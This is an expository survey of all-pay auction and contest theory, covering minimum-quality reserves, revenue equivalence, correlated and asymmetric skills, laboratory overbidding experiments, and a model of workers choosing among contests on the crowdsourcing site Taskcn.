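A larger field increases total quality, but a growing share of it comes from a few highly skilled entrants. Extra rivals raise the bid needed to win but also make winning less likely. For someone with skill 1, who always wins, only the first effect matters. For someone with skill 0.5, the second effect outweighs the first from the start. With nine rivals, their chance of being the best is one in 512, so much work isn't worthwhile. Even an entrant with skill 0.9, who is better than nine out of ten people, bids most when there are four entrants.

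In a contest with ten entrants, about 64% of them submit work of quality below 0.01. They are responding sensibly to poor odds, though an organiser might think they were careless or hadn't understood the brief. Entering is even less attractive in practice than in the model, which has no fixed cost of taking part. With ten entrants and a $1,000 reward, someone with skill 0.5 expects to make about 20 cents, too little to make up for a few minutes spent reading the brief.

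Everybody with some skill submits something, because nobody can be sure that a stronger rival has entered. In lobbying with known values, by contrast, only the two firms with the highest values bid if all the values differ.

### Setting a minimum quality

Suppose the organiser wants entries only from people with skill r or more. It can't observe skill, so it has to refuse entries below some minimum quality. Someone with skill exactly r wins only if all the rivals have less skill and stay out, which happens with probability F(r)ⁿ⁻¹. The reward is worth r to them in units of quality, so they just break even if the minimum is

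r · F(r)ⁿ⁻¹.

Chawla and colleagues give this formula for the reserve. When skills are evenly spread, the reserve equals rⁿ, and everyone with skill above r bids ((n − 1)/n) · vⁿ + rⁿ/n. The reserve keeps out entrants with skill below r and raises everyone else's bid by the same small amount, rⁿ/n.

For two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, Riley and Samuelson calculate that excluding bidders with values below 0.5 raises a seller's expected revenue from 1/3 to 5/12, a gain of 25%. By revenue equivalence, an all-pay contest gains the same amount in expected total quality. To exclude the same entrants, the organiser would announce a minimum quality of 0.25, and a quarter of the time nobody would enter. With five entrants, expected total quality rises only from 0.667 to 0.672, because competition already induces most of the effort that the minimum is meant to induce.

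Turning work away can increase the total. Riley and Samuelson explain why with a second-price auction between two bidders. A reserve price slightly above zero loses a sale only if both bidders value the item at less than the reserve. This is unlikely, and the seller would have received very little in that case anyway. It is much more likely that only one bidder's value is below the reserve, and the other bidder then pays more than they would without it.

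They also proved that the best cutoff for a seller who wants the largest total doesn't depend on the number of bidders. If the seller has no use for an unsold prize, the cutoff satisfies r = (1 − F(r))/f(r), which gives 0.5 for evenly spread values. In a winner-pays auction, the seller can announce 0.5 as the lowest acceptable bid. The organiser of an all-pay contest has a harder job because the minimum quality that keeps out the same people depends heavily on how many rivals they expect. That minimum is 0.25 with two entrants, about 0.03 with five and about 0.001 with ten. An organiser who set it at 0.25 and then drew ten entrants would discourage everyone with skill below about 0.87.

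### When revenue equivalence holds

For the all-pay auction to raise the same amount on average as the usual winner-pays auctions, the following conditions are sufficient:

- bidders are indifferent to risk
- their values are independent, so a bidder's own value is no guide to anyone else's
- all the values come from the same distribution
- the prize goes to the bidder with the highest value, or to nobody if that value is below a cutoff that is the same in each auction
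- a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to earn nothing

Auctions that meet these conditions can be very strange. In Riley and Samuelson's Sad Loser auction, two bidders each pay an entry fee of 1/4 and then bid. The higher bidder wins the prize and gets their bid back, while the lower bidder loses theirs. Bids grow without limit as a bidder's value approaches 1, yet the seller's expected revenue is still 5/12, the same as in an ordinary auction with the best reserve price.

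The theorem does not hold when a tenant has the right to match any offer for the house they rent. The tenant matches an outside buyer's offer if the house is worth that much to them. In Riley and Samuelson's example, values are evenly spread and the minimum price is 0.5. An outside buyer who values the house at 0.9 offers 0.5, and a tenant who values it at 0.6 matches the offer and gets the house. Because the house doesn't always go to the person who values it most, the seller's expected revenue can differ. Here it is 3/8, which is 10% below the highest the seller could achieve.

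### When one entrant's skill is a clue to the others'

Entrants' skills are not independent if they depend partly on the task. A programmer who finds a problem easy may suspect that the problem itself is easy and that rivals are doing just as well.

Krishna and Morgan explain why, with a moderate link of this kind, the all-pay auction raises more revenue than the first-price auction, where only the winner pays. Each bidder has a signal about the prize, and a high signal suggests that rivals have high signals too, so any given bid is more likely to lose. In the first-price auction, a bidder who is more likely to lose is also less likely to pay. In the all-pay auction the bidder pays either way, so expected payments rise faster with the signal and the seller collects more.

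Neither the all-pay auction nor the second-price auction always raises more, and the difference can be tiny. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, two bidders have mildly related signals between 0 and 1, and each values the prize at exactly their own signal. By their formulas, a bidder with the highest signal pays an average of 0.557 in the all-pay auction and 0.556 in the second-price auction. If the prize is worth the fourth power of the signal instead, the second-price auction raises more.

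If the link is strong, bids may no longer rise with skill. Krishna and Morgan describe an example by Robert Weber in which two bidders' signals are either both between 0 and 1 or both between 1 and 2. A bidder with a signal just below 1 knows that the rival's is almost certainly lower and would bid high, while a bidder with a signal just above 1 knows that the rival's is almost certainly higher and would bid close to nothing. The derivation above assumed that bids rise with skill, so it doesn't apply here.

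*All-pay auctions with affiliated binary signals* (Chi, Murto and Välimäki, 2019) analyses the case of only two possible signals. Because there are so few levels, entrants at each level randomise their bids, much as they do when values are known. Suppose two entrants have skills that are independent and equally likely to be 1 or 0.8. The less skilled bid between 0 and 0.4 and earn nothing on average, while the more skilled bid between 0.4 and 0.9 and earn an average of 10% of the reward.

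When the two entrants have the same skill more than half the time, the more skilled entrant's profit shrinks, reaching zero when the skills match about 56% of the time. Beyond that, the two ranges of bids overlap. If the skills match 60% of the time, a less skilled entrant who meets a more skilled one wins about 14% of the time, and neither makes a profit on average. The lack of profit follows from a general result by Chi and colleagues that no bidder in the all-pay auction makes a profit on average whenever bidders with lower values sometimes beat those with higher ones.

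This also affects which auction format raises more revenue. Chi and colleagues found that with two bidders who each have their own value for the prize, the all-pay auction still raises more than the standard auctions. With many bidders, the standard auctions can raise more, because they always give the prize to a bidder who values it most, while the all-pay auction may not.

Researchers are still studying how much correlation is possible before the increasing equilibrium fails. In *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection*, He, Sun and Xu (2026) proved that an increasing equilibrium exists for a class of auctions that includes all-pay auctions with related types, and that it is robust to small mistakes by rivals. Any such result needs conditions that rule out cases like Weber's.

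When bidders' values are correlated, a seller who can choose any payment rule may do far better than with any of these formats. Myerson gives an example in which two bidders each value an object at either 10 or 100. Both values are 10 a third of the time, both are 100 a third of the time, and they differ otherwise. A second-price auction would raise 40 on average. Myerson's scheme raises an average of 70, the object's full value to the bidder who values it most, by making anyone who reports a low value accept a side bet on the other's report. The bet is fair for a bidder whose value is low but unfavorable for one who is lying. If the values were independent, the bet couldn't separate the two, because both would judge its odds the same way.

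### When entrants come from different pools

A contest may attract both professionals and students, and entrants may know which group each rival belongs to. If the two groups' skills come from different distributions, no single bidding function describes both groups.

Amann and Leininger solved this problem for two bidders. They matched each skill level of one bidder to the level at which the other makes the same bid, and showed that only one such matching is consistent with equilibrium. In one of their examples, the chance of having skill v or less is v⁵ for the stronger bidder and v² for the weaker, so their average skills are 0.83 and 0.67. The weaker bidder bids nothing when their skill is below 3/8, which has a probability of 9/64, or about 14%. At high skill levels, the weaker bidder bids more than the stronger one would with the same skill. For example, the weaker bidder with skill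 0.63 bids as much as the stronger bidder with skill 0.8.

Their method requires solving a differential equation, and smooth distributions. Ding (2026), in *An Explicit Solution for the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Arbitrary Type Distributions*, found a direct formula that works for any two independent distributions, as long as neither puts positive probability on a skill of exactly zero and skills have an upper limit. The idea is to describe entrants by their percentile within their own group. Let Q(p) be the skill of someone at percentile p, written as a fraction. One unit of quality costs that person 1/Q(p). Add up these costs for everyone above percentile p:

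S(p) = ∫ₚ¹ dt / Q(t).

Ding proved that a student and a professional make the same bid when S has the same value for both. Write φ(p) for the professional's percentile that matches a student at percentile p. The student's bid then rises with p at the rate

b′(p) = Q_prof(φ(p)),

the skill of the matching professional. To see why, consider a professional who thinks about raising their bid just enough to beat a further 1% of students. They would gain 1% of what winning is worth to them. In equilibrium the extra cost must be equal to that gain, so the students' bids must be spaced accordingly.

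Suppose students' skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and professionals' between 0 and 2. Then S(p) is −ln p for students and half that for professionals, which gives φ(p) = p². A student at percentile p bids 2p³/3. A student with skill 0.8 ties with a professional with skill 1.28, and so beats a professional with skill 1.2. A student with skill 0.3 ties with a professional with skill 0.18, and so loses to a professional with skill 0.2. The less skilled entrant can therefore win whether it is the student or the professional. The student wins a third of the time but is the more skilled entrant only a quarter of the time.

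Ding showed that errors like these are unavoidable. With two entrants, the more skilled one is certain to win only if both skills come from the same distribution. When the distributions differ, the all-pay auction and a second-price auction no longer give the prize to the same people, so revenue equivalence between them fails.

The formula also shows when one side will sometimes bid nothing. In Amann and Leininger's example, a unit of quality costs the stronger bidder 1.25 on average and the weaker bidder 2. The weaker bidder sometimes bids nothing because its average is higher. Everyone submits something in the example with students and professionals, where this average is infinite for both groups because some people in each have almost no skill.

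Becoming more skilled doesn't always help. Ding gives an example in which one entrant is known to have skill 2 and the other's skill is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The second entrant stays out 61% of the time, but earns about 21% of the reward when its skill is close to 1. If its skill is instead known to be 1, which is at least as high as any skill it could have had before, it earns nothing. The stronger rival bids more aggressively, and the weaker entrant can no longer profit from the rival's uncertainty about its skill.

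### How the results compare with known values

When bidders know each other's values, they have to randomise their bids. A bidder who knows only its own skill doesn't need to randomise, but its rivals can't distinguish its bid from a random one. Amann and Leininger proved that as two bidders' values become nearly certain to be equal, the distribution of bids under private information approaches the one that randomising would produce.

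Suppose, for example, that the chance of an entrant having skill v or less is v⁹⁹. About 95% of entrants then have a skill between 0.97 and 1. With two entrants, the formula gives a bid of 0.99 · v¹⁰⁰, which is 0.05 at skill 0.97, 0.36 at skill 0.99 and 0.99 at skill 1. Each entrant's skill determines its bid, but an observer who took the entrants to be equally skilled would see bids scattered almost evenly between 0 and 1. This makes the mixed strategies of the lobbying game easier to believe, because they can stand for small private differences that the model leaves out.

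With skills spread evenly between 0 and 1, two entrants spend half the reward between them. They spend 99% of it in the example with v⁹⁹, and two bidders with equal and known values spend all of it on average. Amann and Leininger conclude that full dissipation is a limiting case, and that some of the prize's value is left over whenever bidders have private information.

The two models give opposite results when one of two equal rivals becomes slightly stronger. With known values, total spending falls because the weaker bidder is discouraged. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, found that with private values total spending rises, and that at first both bidders spend more. If two bidders each value a prize at 1 and one value rises to 1.2, expected total spending falls by 8%. If their values are instead spread evenly from 0 to 1 and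 one bidder's range is extended to 1.2, the total rises by 9%. A rival who is stronger on average may still be weak in a given contest, so the other bidder has less reason to give up. Kirkegaard notes that the argument for barring the strongest lobbyist builds on the result for known values.

Kirkegaard assumed that values can be as low as zero, and Ding's formula shows that this assumption matters a great deal. If two entrants' skills are spread evenly over the same range, one unit wide, then raising all of one entrant's possible skills by the same small amount increases total effort if the range starts below 1 and reduces it if the range starts above 1. A slightly stronger rival therefore increases total effort when skills lie between 0.5 and 1.5. When skills lie between 2 and 3, even the weakest possible entrant is two thirds as good as the best, and a slightly stronger rival reduces total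 effort through discouragement, as in the lobbying game.

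## Laboratory auctions for a prize of known value

In equilibrium, equal bidders who all know what a prize is worth should together spend its value on average. People who play this game for money in a laboratory usually spend more, at least at first.

### Groups of four over 60 rounds

In *An Experimental Investigation of Overdissipation in the All Pay Auction*, Lugovskyy, Puzzello and Tucker (2008) had 144 students in New Zealand bid in groups of four for a prize worth 1,000 francs, the experiment's own currency. The students played 60 rounds, which gave them far more practice than earlier experiments with groups this large, and they saw all four bids after each round. They started with 65,000 francs to cover their losses and kept whatever was left.

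In some sessions the computer formed new groups after every round, so nobody met the same rival twice in a row. In others the groups never changed. Lugovskyy and colleagues also suspected that people who have come to take part in an auction dislike bidding zero because it feels like sitting out. So in a third set of sessions, again with fixed groups, they allowed bids as low as −1,000, where the bidder received 1,000 francs. In theory this only lowers every bid by 1,000. These students started with 5,000 francs, which kept their expected earnings the same.

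The table shows average total spending per auction. In the last column, a bid of −1,000 counts as zero.

| Rounds | New groups each round | Fixed groups | Fixed groups, negative bids allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 2,146 | 1,769 | 1,631 |
| 11–20 | 1,652 | 1,368 | 1,400 |
| 21–30 | 1,607 | 1,421 | 1,237 |
| 31–40 | 1,228 | 1,247 | 1,110 |
| 41–50 | 1,331 | 1,273 | 1,214 |
| 51–60 | 1,248 | 1,158 | 998 |

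When students were put in new groups each round, their combined spending was at first more than twice the prize's value. Spending fell in all three versions, but groups stopped spending more than the prize was worth only in the last ten rounds of the version with fixed groups and negative bids.

The differences between the columns are less certain than the fall over time. Fixed groups spent significantly less than changing groups only in the first ten rounds, and the evidence that allowing negative bids reduced spending is weak (p = 0.09 over all 60 rounds). Students did choose the lowest possible bid more often when negative bids were allowed (44% of the time, compared with 31% in the ordinary fixed groups). Some of the zero bids in fixed groups look like attempts to collude, since four students who all bid zero would share the prize without paying anything. A student would bid zero for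 several rounds and then give up when the others didn't follow.

Some students bid more than 1,000 for a prize worth 1,000, which guarantees a loss. They made such bids in every block of ten rounds, even though they had answered a quiz question about this before the experiment.

The stakes were small, so students had little reason to work out a better strategy. The prize was worth about 19 New Zealand cents at the exchange rate in the instructions for fixed groups. Overbidding cost the average student in those groups about one dollar over the hour-and-a-half session, and less than a cent per round by the end.

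### Bids at both extremes

Average bids can hide how individuals bid. In *Bimodal Bidding in Experimental All-Pay Auctions*, Ernst and Thöni (2013) had 52 first-year students in Switzerland bid for a prize of 100 points, worth one Swiss franc, in groups of two or three. Each student played ten rounds in a fixed group, where they saw all earlier bids, and ten in changing groups, where they received no information about the results.

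In the fixed groups, bids averaged 42.0 in pairs and 36.9 in groups of three. Neither average differs significantly from the predicted values of 50 and 33.3. Without feedback, the averages were higher, at 59.5 and 41.2, and the average for pairs was significantly above the prediction.

Students mostly bid either very little or close to 100, whereas the theory predicts that two bidders will choose every amount between 0 and 100 equally often. Students bid this way in both group sizes, with and without feedback.

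Most students made both low and high bids, so the two clusters don't simply reflect a split between cautious and bold people. With feedback, three quarters of students had a gap of at least 90 points between their lowest and highest bids, and students changed their bid from one round to the next 90% of the time. They randomised their bids, as the theory predicts, but not with the predicted probabilities.

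A bidder who knew how the students bid could have made money. The most profitable bid was about 6 in a pair and 13 in a group of three, just above the cluster of low bids.

### Why the early experiments disagreed

Davis and Reilly (1998), in *Do too many cooks always spoil the stew?*, found that bidders consistently spent more than the theory predicts. Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998), in *An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking*, found that bids matched the theory almost perfectly. In each of 30 rounds, their subjects faced a new rival and bid a whole number of points for a 13-point prize. The average bid was 5.96 points, compared with a predicted 6, and combined bids exceeded the prize in 38% of auctions, compared with a predicted 39%.

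Davis and Reilly's experiment had four active bidders and 15 rounds. Potters and colleagues objected that those bidders could run short of cash, which changes the equilibrium, and that some had played a different game first. In their own experiment, they gave each subject a fresh 15 points every round and a table showing what each bid would earn against each possible rival bid.

Group size is probably the most important difference, because it determines how much careless bidders spend in total. Someone who picks a bid at random between zero and the value of the prize will bid half that value on average. Two people who do this together spend 100% of the prize's value on average, which is also the equilibrium amount, while four spend 200%. Researchers therefore can't use average spending to distinguish equilibrium play from random bidding when they test pairs.

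The next table makes this comparison for several experiments, including one in which Gneezy and Smorodinsky ran ten rounds with fixed groups of four to twelve. Lugovskyy and colleagues report their result for groups of four.

| Experiment | Bidders | Equilibrium spending | Blind bidding | Observed spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potters and colleagues | 2 | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Ernst and Thöni, with feedback | 2 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
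| Ernst and Thöni, no feedback | 2 | 100% | 100% | 119% |
| Ernst and Thöni, with feedback | 3 | 100% | 150% | 111% |
| Ernst and Thöni, no feedback | 3 | 100% | 150% | 124% |
| Gneezy and Smorodinsky | 4 | 100% | 200% | 194% |
| Lugovskyy and colleagues, new groups, rounds 1–10 | 4 | 100% | 200% | 215% |
| Lugovskyy and colleagues, new groups, rounds 51–60 | 4 | 100% | 200% | 125% |

(Equilibrium spending is 92% in the experiment by Potters and colleagues because bids had to be whole numbers.)

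Inexperienced groups of four spent about as much as blind bidders would, but with practice their spending moved most of the way to the equilibrium. Pairs were close to the equilibrium from the start, but that is weak evidence that they understood the game.

The way subjects received their money may also have affected their bids. Lugovskyy and colleagues suggest that paying subjects a new allowance each round, only slightly larger than the prize, reduced bids in the experiment by Potters and colleagues. In Lugovskyy and colleagues' own version with negative bids, a student who made the lowest bid similarly received 1,000 francs every round. That version may have reduced spending because of this payment, and not because it made low bids feel like taking part.

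### When bidders know only their own value

With private values, the theory predicts a specific bid for each value, so experimenters can check individual bids as well as totals. Noussair and Silver (2006), in *Behavior in all-pay auctions with incomplete information*, found that all-pay auctions raised significantly more than the equilibrium amount. They also raised more than auctions in which only the winner pays, contrary to revenue equivalence. Bids moved towards the equilibrium as subjects gained experience.

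In *Workaholics and dropouts in optimal organizations*, Müller and Schotter (2010) ran contests in which subjects differed in ability. Low-ability subjects made little or no effort and high-ability subjects made too much, whereas in theory effort should rise smoothly with ability. These errors offset each other, so total effort was close to the theoretical prediction.

*Rent Seeking with Regretful Agents*, by Hyndman, Ozbay and Sujarittanonta, reports a similar split in bids. In the experiment, 120 University of Maryland students bid in pairs, with values spread evenly between 0 and 100. In half of the sessions, losers learned the winning bid after each auction. In the others, they learned only that they had lost. The equilibrium column below averages the two-bidder formula, v²/200 on this scale, over each range of values.

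| Bidder's value | Equilibrium bid | Average bid, winning bid hidden | Average bid, winning bid shown | Zero bids, hidden | Zero bids, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 48% | 35% |
| 20–40 | 4.7 | 9.2 | 13.8 | 33% | 16% |
| 40–60 | 12.7 | 18.2 | 27.8 | 26% | 12% |
| 60–80 | 24.7 | 37.3 | 46.3 | 10% | 3% |
| 80–100 | 40.7 | 56.4 | 65.7 | 7% | 0% |

Total bids should have averaged 33 per auction, but they averaged 51 when the winning bid was hidden and 65 when it was shown. Over the last five rounds the averages fell to 42 and 60, so practice reduced overbidding much less when losers could see the winning bid. The bidder with the higher value should always win, but won only 73% of the time when the winning bid was hidden and 82% when it was shown.

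Overbidding cost the bidders nearly all the profit they should have made from their private values. Students received $20 for taking part, plus or minus the result of one auction. In equilibrium the auction would have added about $3.30 on average, but it added only 36 cents. Women earned less than men because they dropped out less often and bid more when they stayed in.

Hyndman and colleagues estimate that, against rivals who bid like this, the best bid was zero for students with values below about 27 when the winning bid was hidden and below about 43 when it was shown.

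### Mistakes

The simplest explanation of overbidding is that people make mistakes. Because bids cannot fall below zero, mistakes push the average up whenever the predicted bid is low. Potters and colleagues found evidence for this by also running the raffle form of the Tullock contest, in which each player should bid 3 out of a possible 15. The two players' combined bids averaged 10.1 instead of the predicted 6. In the all-pay auction between two bidders, the predicted average is near the middle of the range, so upward and downward mistakes roughly cancel.

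Anderson, Goeree and Holt turned this idea into an equilibrium model in 1998. Bidders in the model choose at random, but they are less likely to make mistakes that cost more, and they take each other's mistakes into account. The model can reproduce Davis and Reilly's data. It also predicts that overspending grows with the number of bidders. Gneezy and Smorodinsky's results only partly support this prediction, because group size made no difference in their later rounds.

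The fall in spending over 60 rounds also suggests that many early bids were mistakes. *Playing the field in all-pay auctions* (Stephenson and Brown, 2020) supports this explanation. Its subjects could change their bids at any moment and see the effect on their payoffs almost immediately. With this much faster experience, they bid less than the equilibrium predicts instead of more. Their bids kept moving in cycles, much as fixed bids do in the theory.

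Random mistakes can't explain why bids cluster at both ends. As Ernst and Thöni point out, errors make a distribution flatter, so they would not add a second peak near 100.

### Attitudes to risk

Economists often attribute high bids in ordinary auctions to risk aversion, since a bidder who dislikes uncertainty will bid more to improve the chance of winning. In an all-pay auction with known values, risk aversion has the opposite effect. A bidder can avoid all risk by bidding zero, so a risk-averse bidder needs a better chance of winning than a risk-neutral one to make the same positive bid, and equilibrium bids fall.

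Suppose two bidders would each accept a guaranteed 38 points in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing. With the standard exponential form of risk aversion, they would bid 42 on average for a prize of 100, compared with 50 if they were risk-neutral. Risk aversion therefore can't explain why groups of four spent too much.

Risk aversion is a better explanation when bidders have private values. Fibich, Gavious and Sela showed in 2006 that risk-averse bidders with low values bid less than risk-neutral ones, while those with high values bid more. A bidder with a low value will probably lose, so bidding less limits the loss. A bidder with a high value will probably win, and bidding a little more works like insurance against paying a large bid and getting nothing.

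Hyndman and colleagues consider risk aversion the best explanation of their results, because students with low values often bid zero and those with high values bid too much. But students with values below 20 still bid 4 on average, several times the equilibrium amount, although risk aversion should have made them bid below equilibrium. Some of them must have been making mistakes or bidding for another reason.

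Ernst and Thöni explain the two clusters with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice. In this theory, people judge results as gains or losses from where they started, and they avoid risk when they stand to gain but seek it when they stand to lose. A gain of g has value gᵅ, and a loss of l has value −λlᵅ. Each further point matters less than the one before if α is below 1, and losses weigh more than equal gains if λ is above 1.

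In a mixed strategy, every bid must feel as good as bidding zero. For two bidders and a prize of 100, this gives the probability of a bid of x or less:

F(x) = λxᵅ / ((100 − x)ᵅ + λxᵅ).

Ernst and Thöni estimate α at 0.30 and λ at 0.87. With these values, 31% of bids are below 10, 37% are above 90, and 32% fall in between, a range that would contain 80% of bids if they were evenly spread. High bids are tolerable because losing 90 feels only about twice as bad as losing 10. Bids in the middle are unattractive because they win less often than high bids, and losing them feels almost as bad.

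The model fits the shape of the bids well, but Ernst and Thöni chose its two parameters to fit these same bids. Their estimate of λ is also surprisingly low, since most studies of lotteries put it well above 1, and Tversky and Kahneman estimated it at 2.25. If two bidders felt losses 2.25 times as strongly as gains and were otherwise indifferent to risk, they would bid only 37 on average. Müller and Schotter also found people going to extremes, but they explain their dropouts and workaholics by loss aversion, so the two explanations imply opposite views of how strongly people feel losses.

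### Regret, spite and the pleasure of winning

Hyndman and colleagues designed their experiment to test regret. A loser may regret having paid anything at all, and may also regret not having bid more if the winning bid turns out to be less than the prize was worth to them. If a bidder with value v bids x and loses to a lower-than-v bid of w, their payoff in this model is

−x − ax − g(v − w),

where a measures regret at having paid and g measures regret at having missed an affordable win. The last term disappears when the winning bid stays hidden, because the loser can't know what they missed. Showing the winning bid should therefore raise bids, and it did. Students who found that they had lost at an affordable price also tended to bid more in the next auction, and the more so the larger the gain they had missed.

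Students who saw the winning bid dropped out half as often as the others. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that they raised their bids because they learned how high others were bidding, since the best response to such aggressive rivals was to drop out more often.

Regret explains the difference between the two treatments but not why bids were too high in both. When the winning bid is hidden, only the regret at having paid remains. On a scale where the highest value is 1, the equilibrium bid is then v²/(2 + 2a(1 − v)), which is never above the v²/2 predicted without regret. Actual bids were about 50% too high. There is also some doubt about regret in other auctions. *Spite vs. risk* (Kirchkamp and Mill, 2019) notes that a large study of winner-pays auctions failed to reproduce the effect of regret.

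Kirchkamp and Mill favour spite as the explanation for the bids, meaning that losers suffer from the winner's profit. They tested it in the second-price all-pay auction, or war of attrition, because risk aversion lowers equilibrium bids there while spite raises them, except at high values. They measured their subjects' spite and risk aversion, and found that spite explained the bids better in this auction, while risk aversion explained them better in an auction where only the winner pays. They also show that spite raises equilibrium bids at every value in the ordinary all-pay auction.

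Bidders may also enjoy winning, and so bid as if the prize were worth more than its cash value. This could explain why students paid more than 1,000 francs for 1,000 francs, which no attitude to monetary risk can justify. Ernst and Thöni suggest it may also explain their low estimate of λ, because a bidder who enjoys winning will seem less bothered by losses, but their data can't distinguish enjoyment of winning from a weaker aversion to losses.

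To explain the spending in the experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues, the pleasure of winning would have to be worth more than 1,100 francs in the first ten rounds with new groups and about 250 in the last ten. A fall this large looks more like learning than people tiring of winning. Spite and the pleasure of winning should also affect pairs, but the pairs studied by Potters and colleagues did not overspend. Mistakes remain the best explanation for the high early totals and the effect of group size. They do not explain the clusters of very high and very low bids, which prospect theory explains better than the alternatives do.

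### Bids paid in time, and bidders recruited online

Contest entrants usually spend time rather than money, and they might be more or less careful with it. *Contests with money and time* (Breaban, Noussair and Popescu, 2018) compared the two. In the time auction, subjects had to sit in the laboratory with nothing to do for a set period, and they bid extra minutes for the chance to leave early. Losing bidders also had to stay for the extra minutes they had bid. Subjects overbid about as much with time as with money, and on average they lost in both auctions. Those who did well on a test of careful reasoning made better decisions with money, but not with time.

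Bachrach, Kash and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic behavior and learning in all-pay auctions*, ran the auction with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. They also overbid, and their bids also fell into a high cluster and a low cluster. The workers learned poorly compared with standard learning algorithms. Bachrach and colleagues suggest that organisers teach entrants contest strategy, which would be fair to the entrants but might reduce their effort.

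Organisers also decide what entrants and onlookers can see. Bos, Gomez-Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Signalling in Auctions*, found that an all-pay auction raised more than two winner-pays formats when an outside observer could see what each bidder had paid, but was worse at giving the prize to the bidder who valued it most. *Simultaneous versus sequential all-pay auctions* (2025) compares contests in which everyone chooses their effort at once with contests in which later entrants see earlier entrants' efforts first. The best entry was better on average when everyone chose at once, in both theory and experiment. An organiser who needs only one good entry therefore has a reason to keep submissions hidden until the deadline.

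## How workers choose among many contests: a model and data from Taskcn

A contest site runs many contests at once, and a designer with limited time has to choose which to enter. A large reward is attractive but draws more rivals, so what a client gains by raising a reward depends on what other clients offer. Researchers could study these choices on the Chinese site Taskcn because each task's page listed the reward, the entrants and the winner.

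### How Taskcn worked

Taskcn opened in 2006. A client posted a task with a reward, a closing date and the number of winners, and any registered user could enter. The site collected the reward from the client. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2012), in *Crowdsourcing with All-pay Auctions*, report that it paid 80% to the winner and kept 20% as its fee. Of the tasks posted up to March 2009, 76.5% had a single winner. Graphic design and website tasks paid around 400 yuan on average (roughly $60), while translations and slogans paid less than half that.

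*Crowdsourcing and Knowledge Sharing* (Yang, Adamic and Ackerman, 2008) covers all 3,112 tasks completed on Taskcn in its first year and a half. The average task drew 184 entrants. Of the 185,429 people who entered at least one task, only 5,953 (3.2%) ever won.

Accounts differ on whether entrants could see each other's work. Yang and colleagues write that entries stayed hidden until the task ended. According to Liu and colleagues, anyone could view an entry unless its author paid for protection or sent the client an encrypted file. If entries were visible, late entrants could respond to early ones, which they can't do in a sealed-bid auction.

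### Picking a contest and then competing in it

*Crowdsourcing and All-Pay Auctions* (DiPalantino and Vojnovic, 2009) models a site with many contests in two stages. Each worker knows their own skill and all the rewards, and first picks one contest. The workers who picked the same contest then compete in an all-pay auction without knowing one another's skills.

To choose, a worker has to know what each contest would bring them after the cost of the work. Let R be the reward and W(v) the chance that someone with skill v wins. In units of quality, the worker's payoff from an entry of quality x is v · R · W(v) − x. A slightly more skilled worker could copy that entry, as in a single contest, so the gain rises with skill at the rate R · W(v). Adding up these increases from zero gives

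gain(v) = R · ∫₀ᵛ W(t) dt.

Each worker enters the contest that offers them the largest expected gain. This gain is the reward times the chance of winning, accumulated over all skill levels up to the worker's own.

If everyone within some range of skill is willing to enter either of two contests, the two gains must rise with skill at the same rate across that range, so the worker's expected prize, R · W(v), is the same in both. Deng, Li and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (2025), for contests that may also reward runners-up. In equilibrium, workers enter the contest where their expected prize is highest, just as they would if effort cost nothing and skill alone decided the ranking.

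This makes the model easy to solve by starting with the most skilled worker and moving down. Suppose there are three workers, each with a skill drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and two contests that offer $400 and $100. The best possible worker would win either contest, so they pick the $400 one. If everyone more skilled than v also picks it, a worker with skill v wins there with probability v², the chance that both rivals are weaker. The expected prize is 400v², which is more than $100 when v is above 0.5. Workers in the top half of the skill range therefore enter only the $400 contest.

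Workers in the bottom half must split their entries so that both contests offer the same expected prize, which means entering the $400 contest a third of the time and the $100 contest two thirds of the time. For example, a worker with almost no skill can win only if neither rival enters the same contest. Across all skill levels, each rival enters the $400 contest with probability 2/3 and the $100 contest with probability 1/3. The unskilled worker therefore has a 1/9 chance of winning in the $400 contest and a 4/9 chance in the $100 contest, for an expected prize of about $44 in either.

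| Skill | Chance of winning $400 | Chance of winning $100 | Expected prize | Cost of effort | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 11% | 44% | $44 | $0 | $44 |
| 0.25 | 17% | 69% | $69 | $13 | $56 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 100% | $100 | $30 | $70 |
| 0.75 | 56% | stays out | $225 | $125 | $100 |
| 1 | 100% | stays out | $400 | $248 | $152 |

A worker with skill 0.75 could be sure of winning the $100 contest by matching the best entry anyone there would submit. That would cost about $20 and leave a profit of $80, but the worker's expected profit in the larger contest is $100. The most skilled workers enter only the contests with the highest reward because they lose less than others do from facing strong rivals.

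Workers in the bottom half submit work of the same quality whichever contest they enter. The client who offers $400 gets better work mainly because the strongest workers enter that contest (a sorting effect). That client also gets two entrants on average, compared with one for the client who offers $100.

A third client who offered $40 would attract no workers. Even a worker who was certain to be alone there and could collect the $40 for no effort would expect to do better in the other two contests. In general, the threshold reward equals what the least skilled worker can expect elsewhere, which is $44 in this example.

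The example assumes that a worker is equally skilled at every task. DiPalantino and Vojnovic also consider tasks that need unrelated skills, where a good translator may be a poor designer. They again find an explicit relation between the reward and the number of entrants. By revenue equivalence, their model also describes people choosing among ordinary auctions of different goods.

### What a larger reward buys

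On a large site, the number of people who turn up for any one contest varies randomly around its average. Call the average μ. With many workers choosing independently, the number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that nobody comes is e^(−μ). The least skilled worker wins only when nobody else comes, and must expect the same prize in every contest that attracts entrants. This prize is the threshold reward T, so

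R · e^(−μ) = T, which gives μ = ln(R/T).

The expected number of entrants rises with the logarithm of the reward. Doubling a reward adds about 0.7 entrants (ln 2), and multiplying it by ten adds about 2.3 (ln 10), whatever the original reward. The table applies the formula to a site where the threshold is 50 yuan.

| Reward (yuan) | Expected entrants | Chance that nobody enters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 100% |
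| 100 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 200 | 1.4 | 25% |
| 500 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 3.7 | 2.5% |

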